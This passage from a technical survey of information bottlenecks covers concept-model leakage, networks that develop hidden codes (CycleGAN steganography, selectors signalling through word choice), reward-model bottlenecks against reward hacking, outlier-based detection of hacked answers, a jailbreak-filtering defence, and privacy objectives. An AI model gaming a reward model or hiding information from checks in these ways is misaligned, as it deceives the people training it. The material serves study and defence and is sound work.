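But 76.5% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, random phrases reached 64.9% and meaningful ones 70.8%. When Wang and Paschke gave each of the tree's four nodes as many random phrases as the flat model had in total, the tree's accuracy closely followed the flat model's. The protection seems to come mainly from passing fewer numbers to each decision, and much less from how those numbers are labelled.

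### Codes that networks develop together

Confidences can leak information without any cooperation between encoder and receiver, but training the two together can also produce a private code. Cunningham studied a very simple case in a research project called Distilled Representations. An autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce an input, had to pass 2n random bits through n real numbers. An extra loss pulled each number towards the value of one of the first n bits. The autoencoder learned to encode the other n bits as small variations around those values. Such a code might send 0.95 when the assigned bit is 1 and the hidden bit is 0, and 1.05 when both are 1.

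Cunningham expected separately trained autoencoders to encode the labelled bits in the same way but develop different codes for the rest. Cunningham therefore trained eight of them, froze their decoders, and trained a new encoder whose messages went to a randomly chosen decoder in each batch. The new encoder quickly learned to send the labelled bits. It mostly failed to send the others, and the decoders' reconstructions of those bits were worse than always answering 0.5. The method worked even when fewer than one case in fifty had a preferred encoding. Stopping the training early would have had the same effect in this toy case, because the networks learned the labelled bits first. The project's stated drawbacks included the need to train several models and the possibility that separate networks would develop the same hidden code.

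Follow-up experiments with the bird photographs found such a shared code. They used the original, noisier attribute labels, which made the task harder. Joint models named about 70% of the species correctly and sequential ones about 40%. Two joint models started from the same pretrained image network but had new, randomly initialised final layers. Accuracy hardly changed when each receiver began to get half its messages from the other model's encoder, so the two encoders had learned to add similar information in similar ways.

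A receiver from a sequential model also did better with messages from joint encoders, which it had never trained on, than with messages from its own encoder. Freezing the receiver therefore does not reliably stop the code from forming.

The joint encoders differed most from the sequential one on low-entropy concepts, such as attributes that very few birds have. An attribute present in 1% of photographs has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so encoding it takes up little of its unit's capacity and leaves the rest free to carry other information. A designer might therefore start by removing rare concepts from the list or rounding their values.

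Models trained from scratch did not share a code, although they were also much less accurate. Encoders trained with very different weights on the concept loss also used different codes. That difference would not necessarily make the remedy work, because a receiver that gets messages from both encoders could learn both codes. In four tests, a small network could tell which of two encoders had produced a message between 82% and 98% of the time.

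### Hiding in a picture, or in what is left out

Training can require a message to have a certain overall appearance instead of requiring it to represent a list of concepts. CycleGAN, for example, translates between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps. One network turns photographs into maps, and a second turns maps into photographs. Training requires the maps to look like real maps and the second network to recover the original photograph from the map.

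These demands conflict, because many photographs correspond to the same map. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the networks met both demands by adding a faint, fine-grained pattern to the map. In one example, the photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The roof looked plain grey in the map, but the second network restored every dot.

The pattern was fragile. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too small for a person to notice, disturbed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the pattern. Chu and colleagues did not retrain the networks with such noise, and retraining might have strengthened the pattern instead of removing it. They suggested adding an extra image channel to carry the information openly. Like the side channel in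 concept models, this would reduce the information hidden in the map without reducing what the second network learns.

A message can also carry information through what it omits. Some explanation methods jointly train a selector, which picks out the parts of an input that matter, and a predictor, which receives only those parts. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that this allows the selector to encode the prediction in its choice. In the examination example, a selector could pass on the first word of a correct answer and the last word of a wrong one. The marking model could then mark every answer correctly without learning anything from the words themselves. The position of one word chosen from a 100-word answer can convey up to 6.6 bits.

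Jethani and colleagues address this by training the predictor separately, so that it estimates the answer from any subset of the input, not just the subsets that one selector chooses. If a selector signals the answer with words that don't support it, this predictor's accuracy drops. They use the predictor to test existing selectors and to train new ones. Training with this predictor removes the selector's reward for signalling, but the choice of words can still carry information.

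## What does an explicit compression penalty remove, and at what cost?

The loss in an ordinary concept model charges almost nothing for leaked information, but designers can add a charge. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes minimal concept bottleneck models, which keep the task loss and the concept loss and add a third term:

γ Σⱼ D[p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ)].

The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. p(zⱼ|x) is the encoder's distribution over values of unit j for input x, and q(zⱼ|cⱼ) is a reference distribution that depends only on the true label of concept j. This is the conditional entropy bottleneck's penalty, with a concept label in place of the task label. Before multiplying by γ, its average is at least Σⱼ I(X;Zⱼ|Cⱼ), where each term measures the information a unit carries about the input beyond its concept.

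For a yes-or-no concept, the reference is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The encoder adds noise with the same standard deviation, so the penalty in bits is the squared distance between the encoder's mean and the correct centre, divided by 2 ln 2. Suppose that, for submissions that name the right cause, the examination board's encoder produces a mean of 3.2 for one school and 2.8 for the other. The penalty is 0.029 bits for either school, and once the concept is known, the noisy value carries at most that much information about the school.

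### Five datasets with incomplete concept lists

The researchers deliberately gave their models too few concepts for the task. In MPI3D, a set of images of single objects, the task is to name the object's shape, and the concepts are the object's colour and size, the camera height and the background colour. The object's horizontal position is not one of the concepts, but it helps with the task because the researchers removed images until the concepts and the horizontal position together always determined the shape. The vertical position doesn't help. In Shapes3D, which shows an object in a computer-drawn room, the floor and wall colours help with naming the shape, but the orientation doesn't.

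The other three datasets contain photographs:

- CIFAR-10, with 64 of 143 attributes as concepts;
- the bird photographs, with 12 of 27 groups of attributes;
- AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 animal species, with 20 of 85 attributes.

The remaining attributes are unlisted factors that help with the task. The paper calls every unlisted factor a nuisance, even though the helpful ones aren't independent of the task.

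To measure how much of a factor N was left in the message, the researchers trained two small neural networks. One predicted N from the true concept labels C, and the other predicted it from the labels and the message Z. Their score is

[Ĥ(N|C) − Ĥ(N|C,Z)] / H(N),

where each Ĥ is a network's average log-loss. If a factor has 3 bits of entropy and the message lowers the loss from 3 bits to 2, the score is 33%. A score of zero means only that the message didn't help the second network, so a stronger network might still find something.

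Each cell below gives the average score for the helpful unlisted factors, then the task accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Concept model | Minimal, low γ | Minimal, medium γ | Minimal, high γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0 / 100.0 | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 / 100.0 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
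| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 / 77.4 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.5 / 91.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.9 / 90.1 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

### Why the penalty worked so differently

On MPI3D, the strongest penalty removed all measurable information about horizontal position, and accuracy fell to 24.9%. This is close to the accuracy the listed concepts can support on their own, since two versions of the hard concept model, which sends only yes or no, both reached 24.2%. The drop is therefore a sign that the penalty worked, because the receiver had been using horizontal position to name the shape and could no longer do so.

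In theory, the penalty should have removed this information sooner. Each bit of information beyond the concepts can lower the receiver's log-loss by at most one bit, while the penalty adds at least γ bits to the total loss. Once γ exceeds 1, sending that information should therefore increase the total loss. Yet at γ = 3, the medium setting, the MPI3D score was still 6.7% and the model named 46.0% of the shapes correctly. Either training stopped short of the best solution or the code scales the terms differently from the published formula.

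Factors that don't help with the task disappeared much more easily. Vertical position in MPI3D scored 11.3% in the ordinary network and 7.4% in the concept model, and orientation in Shapes3D scored 42.7% and 20.6%. In the minimal models, both fell to 0.0% at every γ. Keeping such a factor increases the penalty without improving task performance, so even a small γ makes the encoder drop it. However, the minimal models also added noise to their messages, unlike the ordinary concept models. The comparison includes no model with noise but no penalty, so the noise alone may account for part of the difference.

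On CIFAR-10 the penalty hardly changed anything. I think this is partly because it was weaker there. γ was between 0.1 and 0.5, compared with 1 to 5 on the two synthetic datasets, so the benefit of keeping helpful information could still outweigh the penalty.

Second, the CIFAR-10 encoder predicted only about 85% of the concept labels correctly, while on the synthetic datasets it predicted all of them. If the encoder can only tell that a concept has an 80% chance of being present, the mean that minimizes the expected penalty is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. At 90%, it is 2.4. The penalty therefore favors means that reveal how confident the encoder is, which is what leaked information in the experiments of Mahinpei and colleagues. The paper says that complete removal remains difficult on highly varied images and suggests that it depends on the encoder's capacity.

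### What the score can miss

The Shapes3D results show that a low score doesn't rule out extra information in the message. At the lowest γ, the score was 2.5%, but the model still classified every shape correctly, compared with only 29.7% for the hard models. The message must therefore have contained a lot of information about the shape that wasn't in the concepts.

The score can miss this because it tests the floor colour and the wall colour separately. If the shape depends on the combination of the two, a message can reveal the shape without revealing much about either colour. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and reports only whether they match, the report gives one bit of information about the pair but none about either coin alone.

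The score also understates how well hard concept models restrict the receiver, because the researchers measured the units before the models rounded them to yes or no, and the receiver gets only the rounded values. On MPI3D, the two hard models scored 28.2% and 24.3%, about the same as the ordinary concept model, but their low accuracy suggests that rounding removed the helpful information before it reached the receiver. The unrounded values matter to a designer who wants interpretable internal units, but not to one who only wants to restrict a later component.

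The penalty had little effect on concept accuracy. At the highest γ, accuracy was unchanged on CIFAR-10 and half a percentage point lower on the bird dataset and AwA2. Correcting some of the concepts also worked better in the minimal models than in ordinary concept models, where correcting several could even increase the error.

Choosing γ is harder outside an experiment because designers usually have no labels for the unlisted factors. The researchers suggest using measures that need only the concept labels. One is the oracle impurity score, which compares how well each unit predicts the other concepts with how well the true labels predict them. Across the models they tested, its rank correlation with the amount of leftover information ranged from 0.66 to 0.90, depending on the dataset. The score is therefore useful for comparing models, but it can't show that any particular factor is gone.

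### Better concept models without a lower rate

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise I(X;C), the rate of the concept layer, in a network that turns an image X into internal features, then into noisy concept scores C, and then into a class. By the data-processing inequality, limiting the information in the internal features would also limit it in the concepts, but Galliamov and colleagues argue that penalising the concepts directly controls them more strictly.

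Unlike the penalty in a minimal concept model, this penalty also applies to information about the concepts themselves, just as VIB's penalty applies to information about the task label.

The researchers added their penalty to six kinds of concept model. The table shows some of the results for one of the penalty's two versions. "Soft joint" models send confidences and train both parts together, while "hard independent" models send yes-or-no values and train the parts separately. "Impurity score" means the oracle impurity score, which ranges from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

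| Dataset and model | Class accuracy, without → with penalty | Impurity score, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, soft joint | 70.8% → 72.7% | 4.69 → 2.01 |
| Birds, hard independent | 64.4% → 68.9% | 3.77 → 3.58 |
| AwA2, soft joint | 87.6% → 87.8% | 3.01 → 2.62 |
| AwA2, hard independent | 83.6% → 82.3% | 2.01 → 1.78 |
| aPY, soft joint | 79.7% → 85.0% | 2.97 → 2.60 |

The last dataset, aPY, contains photographs of 32 kinds of everyday objects and animals. The gains there and on the birds are fairly convincing, but the abstract's claim that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals is too strong for AwA2, where several did slightly worse. Longer training also made a bigger difference than the penalty. With 1,000 passes through the bird photographs instead of 100, the soft joint model reached 79.5% without the penalty and about 81% with it.

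Compression probably did not cause the improvements. Galliamov and colleagues estimated the rate, I(X;C), in the soft joint models and found that it was higher in the penalised models than in the original, although the penalised models had less leakage by the impurity score. Their explanation is that the original model "over-compresses" and loses useful features, whereas the penalised models keep more information about the class. In another design, IntCEM, the penalty did lower the rate.

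Changing the penalty weight made almost no difference either. As β rose from 0.10 to 0.90, accuracy on the birds stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. The researchers called the results inconclusive and chose 0.5. If the penalty were what limited information in these models, a ninefold increase in its weight should have had a visible effect.

One of the two versions has no separate term for the rate. Its derivation ends with a factor of 1 − β on the terms that train the concepts, so a larger β weakens concept training instead of increasing the penalty on information. The other version includes an estimate of I(X;C), but that version's accuracy was just as insensitive to β. Both versions add noise to the concept scores, which the original models don't have, and this may explain some of the improvement.

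The method may still be useful for building better concept models, but a designer who needs to limit what a receiver learns should measure the rate after training, because the penalty may not have lowered it.

### Reward models that should ignore length

Developers use reward models to train language models. They show people pairs of answers, ask which answer is better, and train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the model predicts that people prefer a with probability

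1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because people often like detailed answers, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model may learn to write longer answers that are no better. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what people want.

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a variational information bottleneck to the reward model. The encoder, a language model, turns each answer into a noisy message, and the receiver, a small network, turns the message into a score. The loss for a pair of answers is the usual preference loss plus β times the sum of the two messages' divergences from a standard normal distribution.

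The stated objective was to penalise only I(X;Z|Y), the information in the message beyond the preference Y. But the derivation replaces this quantity with its upper bound, the full rate I(X;Z). The penalty used in training is therefore the ordinary VIB penalty, and it does not specify which features are undesirable.

Suppose that people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time. Length alone then provides 0.029 bits of information about their choice. If people care only about detail, and the encoder's message already contains the amount of detail, length adds no information about the choice, and the encoder can reduce the compression penalty by dropping it. But if length still helps predict the choice, or is easier to encode than detail, the encoder may keep it. Anything that predicts the recorded choices counts as relevant under the objective, even if people would reject it as a reason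 for choosing an answer.

The first experiments used a larger reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. The researchers used its rankings to train smaller reward models, then trained a language model on each one's scores. A standard reward model's score kept rising late in training while the gold score fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs.

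The InfoRM paper then trained reward models on real human preferences and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting language models. On prompts that ask for help, GPT-4 chose the InfoRM version in 54.5% of cases and the standard version in 12.0%, and rated the rest as ties. When the standard version had a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, InfoRM won 49.0% of comparisons and lost 19.5%. On AlpacaFarm, a more varied set of prompts, InfoRM did about as well as a method that averages the weights of several reward models, winning 30.3% of comparisons and losing 29.2%.

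These results are good evidence that the bottleneck can improve training, but they don't show what it removed. To study length bias, Miao and colleagues compared the average length of the answers that language models wrote after training with each reward model. This comparison can show whether a reward model encourages long answers, but not whether the message still contains information about length.

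### Using the message to detect reward hacking

Miao's group also noticed that answers GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking, such as overcautious or repetitive ones, often lay far from normal answers in the space of messages. They developed this into a method in a 2025 successor to InfoRM. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compare each new answer's message with the messages for answers written before reinforcement learning. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each number in the message normally varies. If the numbers are independent, its square is

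Σᵢ (zᵢ − mᵢ)² / sᵢ²,

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of number i in the earlier messages. If those messages follow a normal distribution, a standard statistical test gives the probability of a distance at least this large. The method flags an answer as reward hacking when that probability falls below a threshold, such as 1%, and uses the share of flagged answers to measure how serious the problem is. Developers can stop training when the share rises. They can also add a penalty on the distance to the language model's training objective, which discourages unusual messages without restricting the choice of each word.

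The researchers found the same pattern of outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. This helps with monitoring training, but it also shows that the messages still contain information about the strange features of hacked answers. If the encoder had discarded everything that distinguishes a hacked answer from a good one, the method would have nothing to detect. Even if all the method's assumptions held, a 1% threshold would flag about 1% of normal answers.

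### What happened to safety features

Comparing a network's features on either side of a bottleneck is a more direct way to find out what the bottleneck removes. *Compression at a Cost* (Liu and Shukla, 2026) did this with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a type of formatting.

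Researchers still have to decide which features matter. *SAFER* (2025), for example, studied safety in ordinary reward models. It selected features whose activity differed strongly between preferred and rejected answers, used GPT-4o to rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept only those with the highest rating. The reward model may not use these features as a person would expect, even though GPT-4o rated them as highly relevant to safety.

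Liu and Shukla trained reward models on preferences about safety, using different penalty weights, and applied sparse autoencoders to the layers just before and just after the bottleneck. The penalty completely removed the features they classed as spurious. It weakened but did not eliminate the safety-relevant features, so the models also lost some information that the designers wanted to keep.

The bottleneck also made the reward models worse overall. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the standard model had a higher average than the model with the best penalty weight. Liu and Shukla describe the compressed models as specialised safety auditors that have lost broader abilities. This is probably because learning preferences about safety doesn't require every feature that helps with other kinds of question. Without a penalty, a reward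 model can keep features it inherited from the original language model even if they rarely help on the new training data, but the penalty discourages it from keeping them.

This contrasts with InfoRM, where the bottleneck improved the language models that people would use. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things. A reward model can be worse at judging a broad set of fixed answers and still be harder for a language model to exploit. But a bottleneck trained on narrow data will probably remove information that might be needed later.

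The 100% figure should also be treated with some caution. If a feature is missing from the second sparse autoencoder, the bottleneck may have removed the information or spread it across several features that are hard to recognise.

### Compressing a prompt before a model reads it

IBProtector puts the bottleneck in front of a language model to defend it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that use tricks to get answers the model would normally refuse to give. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, start from the usual objective. They look for a shortened prompt X′ that minimises

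α I(X;X′) − I(Y;X′),

where X is the original prompt and Y is the response the designers want, such as a refusal. A larger α means more compression.

A small extractor network gives each token t a probability πₜ of staying in the prompt. The tokens it drops become full stops. Since the rate is hard to calculate for long texts, the loss uses this sum instead:

Σₜ [πₜ log(πₜ/r) + (1 − πₜ) log((1 − πₜ)/(1 − r))].

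The number r is the share of tokens the designers want to keep, and its default is one half. At that setting, a token that is certain to be kept adds 1 bit to the penalty, and a token with a 50% chance of being kept adds nothing.

This sum limits only how much the choice of tokens depends on the prompt, not how much information the shortened prompt contains. If every token has a 50% chance of staying, the sum is zero, but about half of the prompt still reaches the language model word for word. Liu and colleagues moved away from the exact rate because it can favour common words such as "the", which contain little information. They also add a term that encourages the extractor to keep neighbouring tokens together.

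They also changed the second half of the objective. Rewarding the extractor only for producing the right response can harm answers to ordinary questions and can teach the extractor to signal the response through its choice of tokens, as the selectors studied by Jethani and colleagues did. The modified loss therefore includes a penalty when the language model's predictions from the shortened prompt differ too much from its predictions from the full one. This protects the quality of answers to harmless questions, but it partly works against the defence when the prompt is a jailbreak, because the full prompt leads the model to the wrong response.

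The designers have to balance these terms. Too little compression leaves a jailbreak's tricks in the prompt, while too much may remove words from an ordinary question that the answer depends on. The harmful request itself is supposed to get through, so that the language model can recognise it and refuse.

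## What if the unwanted information helps with the task?

Sometimes the unwanted variable is evidence about the task. Suppose half of the examination board's submissions come from a northern school, whose candidates get 80% of answers right, and half from a southern school, whose candidates get 20% right. The mark Y and the school S are then binary variables, each split evenly, that agree 80% of the time, so I(Y;S) = 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits.

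If the input determines the mark, a sufficient message contains all the information about the mark. This means that H(Y|Z) = 0, so the mark is a function of the message. By the data-processing inequality, a function of the message can't contain more information about the school than the message does. Therefore

I(Z;S) ≥ I(Y;S).

The message leaks at least 0.278 bits about the school, however strong the compression. Anyone who reads it can work out the mark, guess "northern" for right answers and "southern" for wrong ones, and be correct 80% of the time. The nuisance bound doesn't apply here, because it covers only variables independent of the task.

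*Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also points out that if a classifier never makes mistakes, its output contains exactly as much information about a private attribute as the true labels do.

A designer can reduce the leak further by giving up some accuracy. The message and the mark together contain at least I(Y;S) bits about the school, and the mark can add at most H(Y|Z) bits to what the message already reveals. This gives

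I(Z;S) ≥ I(Y;S) − H(Y|Z).

A message that reveals nothing about the school must therefore leave at least 0.278 bits of uncertainty about the mark. Similarly, the minimal concept models on MPI3D lost most of their accuracy along with information about the object's position.

### What a message can keep with zero leakage

Zhong and colleagues look for the encoder that maximises I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R and I(S;Z) = 0. In the school example, an encoder that knows both the school and the mark can meet the privacy condition with three symbols:

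| Submission | Sends "right" | Sends "wrong" | Sends a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern, right | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Northern, wrong | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Southern, right | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Southern, wrong | 0% | 25% | 75% |

For each school, 20% of messages are "right", 20% are "wrong" and 60% are blank, so the message reveals nothing about the school. It carries 0.4 bits about the mark, the most possible here with zero leakage. A receiver that guesses when the message is blank marks 70% of answers correctly, compared with 80% for one that knows only the school.

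The encoder also treats candidates differently, reporting every right answer from the southern school but only a quarter of those from the northern one. The board might find this harder to defend than a small leak.

If the encoder knew only the mark, it could not send a useful private message, because any message that changed the odds of a right answer would also change the odds of each school. Asoodeh and Calmon point out that an informative message with zero leakage requires an input with more than two possible values. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) gives the exact condition, called weak independence, which is that the probability distributions of S for the different inputs are linearly dependent. This is always true if the input has more possible values than S.

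Such a message may still say nothing about the task. For it to be useful, there must be a way to shift the probabilities of the inputs that changes the odds of Y but not the odds of S. (The formula that Zhong and colleagues give also requires this shift to be orthogonal to every shift that leaves Y's odds unchanged, which looks stricter than necessary.)

In the example, the three-symbol message has a rate of 0.722 bits, so a cap on the rate makes the message less useful only if the cap is lower than that. For higher caps, linear programming, a standard method, finds the best message. For lower caps, Zhong and colleagues developed an algorithm that alternates between updating the encoder and updating the overall frequencies of the symbols. They prove that it converges, but its solution may satisfy the privacy condition only approximately, with an error that depends on the algorithm's settings.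 The algorithm also needs a finite table of the probabilities of X, Y and S, and no one has such a table for essays.

### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider a user who has data X and sends a version of it, Z, to an analyst in return for some service. The analyst is the intended receiver but may also try to infer something private, S. The privacy funnel minimises I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R, which reverses the information bottleneck's objective. It trades privacy against information about the whole input and has no separate task variable.

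They justify measuring the leak by mutual information with a bound on other measures of harm. If the cost of a wrong inference never exceeds L in size, then reading the message lowers the analyst's expected cost by at most

2√2 · L · √I(S;Z),

with the information in nats. For an analyst who tries to guess S, the cost is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. A leak of 0.001 bits then raises the chance of a correct guess by at most about 7 percentage points. For a leak of 0.278 bits, the bound exceeds 100 points and is useless, although the true gain in the school example is 30 points.

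The funnel is hard to optimise because the set of encoders with I(X;Z) ≥ R isn't convex, so an average of two acceptable encoders may be unacceptable. Makhdoumi and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm that starts by giving every input its own symbol, then repeatedly merges the two symbols whose merger lowers I(S;Z) the most, as long as I(X;Z) stays at or above R. Because the algorithm chooses one merger at a time, the final result may not be the best overall.

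The school example shows what can go wrong without a task variable. There are four kinds of submission, and R is 0.7 bits. The algorithm first merges northern right answers with southern wrong ones, which lowers the leak from 1 bit to 0.2. It then merges the other two kinds, reducing the leak to zero, and stops. The resulting message shows only whether the answer was typical of the candidate's school. It carries 0.722 bits about the submission and none about the school, but it also carries none about the mark, because 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers are typical.

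### Adding a penalty on S to the bottleneck

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, keep the task and add a separate penalty on the unwanted variable. They maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − λ I(Z;S).

In the school example with β = 0, the score is 1 − 0.278λ for sending the mark and 0.4 for sending the private three-symbol message. The private message therefore scores higher only when λ is above about 2.2.

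To train with this objective, Moyer and colleagues need an upper bound on I(Z;S). They start from I(Z;S) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S) and add a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the input from the message and S together. The decoder's average log-loss is at least H(X|Z,S), which gives

I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;Z) + decoder loss − H(X|S).

Since the decoder already has S, repeating S in the message increases the rate without improving the reconstruction. But information about the ink can add one bit to the rate and remove one bit from the decoder's loss, so this penalty doesn't discourage it. The designer still needs β to remove nuisances that nobody has specified.

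H(X|S) is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. But nobody knows its value for essays or photographs, so a designer can't use the bound to work out how many bits about S remain.

Moyer and colleagues tested the method on census records of about 45,000 people. The task was to predict whether a person had an income above $50,000, and the unwanted variable was gender. They trained new networks to predict gender from the finished messages:

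| Method | Task accuracy | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 75.2% | 67.5% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| Adversarial training | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Conditional bottleneck | 84.2% | 77.6% |

The conditional bottleneck leaked less than the others without losing accuracy on the task, but it still leaked some information about gender, because the probe beat 67.5%. The link between income and gender doesn't explain that result. Men are the majority in both income groups, so someone who knew only a person's income group would do best by always guessing "male", which is right 67.5% of the time.

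Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, found that the conditional bottleneck leaked even when the unwanted variable didn't help with the task. In a dataset of 1,393 types of chair, a probe identified which of four directions a chair faced with 52% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. In photographs of faces, it identified which of five directions the light came from with 45% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Their own method, which learns a mask that suppresses parts of the message, reduced both results to the level of guessing and was also more accurate on the tasks. The leaks were therefore avoidable, at least as measured by that probe.

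Some related objectives reward a subtly different kind of usefulness. Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, compare several, including the conditional fairness bottleneck, which minimises

I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S,Y) − β I(Y;Z|S).

The last term rewards information about the task for a receiver that is already given S. In the school example, "typical of the school" gets the best possible score because it reveals the mark to a receiver that is given the school. The three-symbol message gets the same score, but only it helps a receiver that isn't given the school. A designer who wants to withhold S should therefore reward I(Z;Y) instead.

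### How compression can favour the wrong feature

If nobody names the unwanted variable, a rate penalty may lead the encoder to keep it and drop something better. Suppose the board now gives one of four equally common grades, so the grade has 2 bits of entropy. The encoder can assess the argument's quality, which gives the right grade 90% of the time and one of the other three at random otherwise. It can also detect whether the submission is typed. In the training year, everyone with one of the top two grades typed and everyone else wrote by hand.

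The score in this table is I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), and all quantities are in bits:

| Message | Rate | Information about the grade | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the argument | 2 | 1.37 | 1.17 | −0.43 |
| Typed or handwritten | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both | 2.35 | 1.73 | 1.49 | −0.39 |

The quality of the argument gives the receiver more information about the grade than typing does, but typing gives more information per bit of rate. At β = 0.9, the best possible message reports only whether the submission is typed. The objective doesn't measure whether a correlation will last. If everyone types the following year, that message will contain no information, while the quality of the argument would still have provided 1.37 bits.

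### When a bottleneck helps after conditions change

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues studied which features remain after compression when the data change after training. Their results depend on whether the reliable features contain all the information the input has about the label.

Compression can help if the other features are enough to determine the answer. Suppose a network must tell cows from camels, the animal's shape always identifies it, and the background matches the animal in 90% of training photographs. A classifier that gives some weight to the background can still make no training errors. Sending both features takes 1.47 bits, while sending the shape alone takes 1 bit and is just as accurate, so a penalty on entropy removes the background.

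Compression can do harm if the reliable features leave some uncertainty about the label. In another of their examples, the label depends on whether two fair yes-or-no features differ, with some random errors. A third feature copies the label, with an error rate that changes between environments. Suppose the first two features together predict the label with 90% accuracy and the copy predicts it with 95% accuracy in training. The copy has 1 bit of entropy and the reliable pair has 2, so the penalty is smaller for sending the copy. This assumes that the encoder sends the two features separately. It could instead use a single bit to send whether they differ, but the copy would still be more accurate in training.

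Ahuja and colleagues deal with such cases by combining compression with invariant risk minimisation. This method uses training data from several environments, such as different years, and requires a single receiver to be optimal for the message in all of them. A cue whose link to the label varies between these environments fails this requirement.

They prove that, for classification with fully informative reliable features, compression finds a predictor that also works in new environments under certain conditions, while invariance alone does not. For linear regression with partly informative features, invariance works and compression alone fails. Combining the two works in both cases. One condition for the classification result is that the reliable features take only values in new environments that also appeared in training. They also prove that without this condition, no deterministic algorithm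 can guarantee success when the training examples of the two classes are clearly separated.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. The table shows accuracy in percent after the change in conditions:

| Data | Ordinary training | Compression | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, where the digit is fully informative | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, where the digit is partly informative | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
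| Terra Incognita, photographs from wildlife cameras | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO, photographs of objects | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The second row has only two classes, so compression brought the network from systematically wrong answers up to the level of guessing.

Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combination when nobody knows how informative the reliable features are, but it isn't always safer in practice. On a simulated version of the cow and camel task, compression alone and the combination both had error rates of 0% with three training environments. With six, compression alone had an error rate of 2% and the combination 43%.

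These experiments also provide little evidence about leakage. They penalised the variance of a layer's outputs, which limits the entropy of those outputs only if there is a fixed amount of noise. Without noise, a network can shrink all of the layer's outputs, which reduces the variance but keeps the same information. Accuracy also can't show whether the message still reveals the colour.

### Who labels the unwanted variable?

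A penalty on I(Z;S) requires someone to decide what S is and label the training examples with it. Moyer and colleagues point out that their encoder doesn't need S after training, which helps when collecting it is expensive or legally risky. Invariant risk minimisation only requires designers to record which environment each training example came from, instead of labelling S, so it works only against cues that vary between those environments.

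Methods for partly labelled data don't necessarily solve this problem. Machado de Freitas and Geiger's method is for datasets in which most examples have no task label. It sets the weight on the task term to zero for those examples and trains on the rest of the objective. It still uses S for every example, so it helps a board with few marks but not one with few records of candidates' schools.

A similar approach could work when labels for S are scarce. The board could apply the task and rate terms of Moyer's objective to every submission and add the penalty on S only for submissions whose school it knows. The decoder would then have to learn from a small sample. Machado de Freitas and Geiger report that they couldn't learn useful messages from datasets as small as 1,000 people, even with complete labels.

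The board could also train a classifier on the known cases and use it to guess the missing schools. If the guesses are wrong 10% of the time at random, a message that is independent of the guessed school is also independent of the true one, but a small leak would measure only about 64% of its true size. A classifier's errors are rarely random, though. If it mistakes every northern candidate with an unusual writing style for a southern one, the penalty may fail to hide those candidates' schools.

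## Does a low measured rate show that little gets through?

Once the examination board has trained an encoder, it needs to know how much the messages reveal. With only a sample of submissions, it has to rely on measurements, which differ in what they can prove:

| Measurement | What a low value proves | What a high value proves |
|---|---|---|
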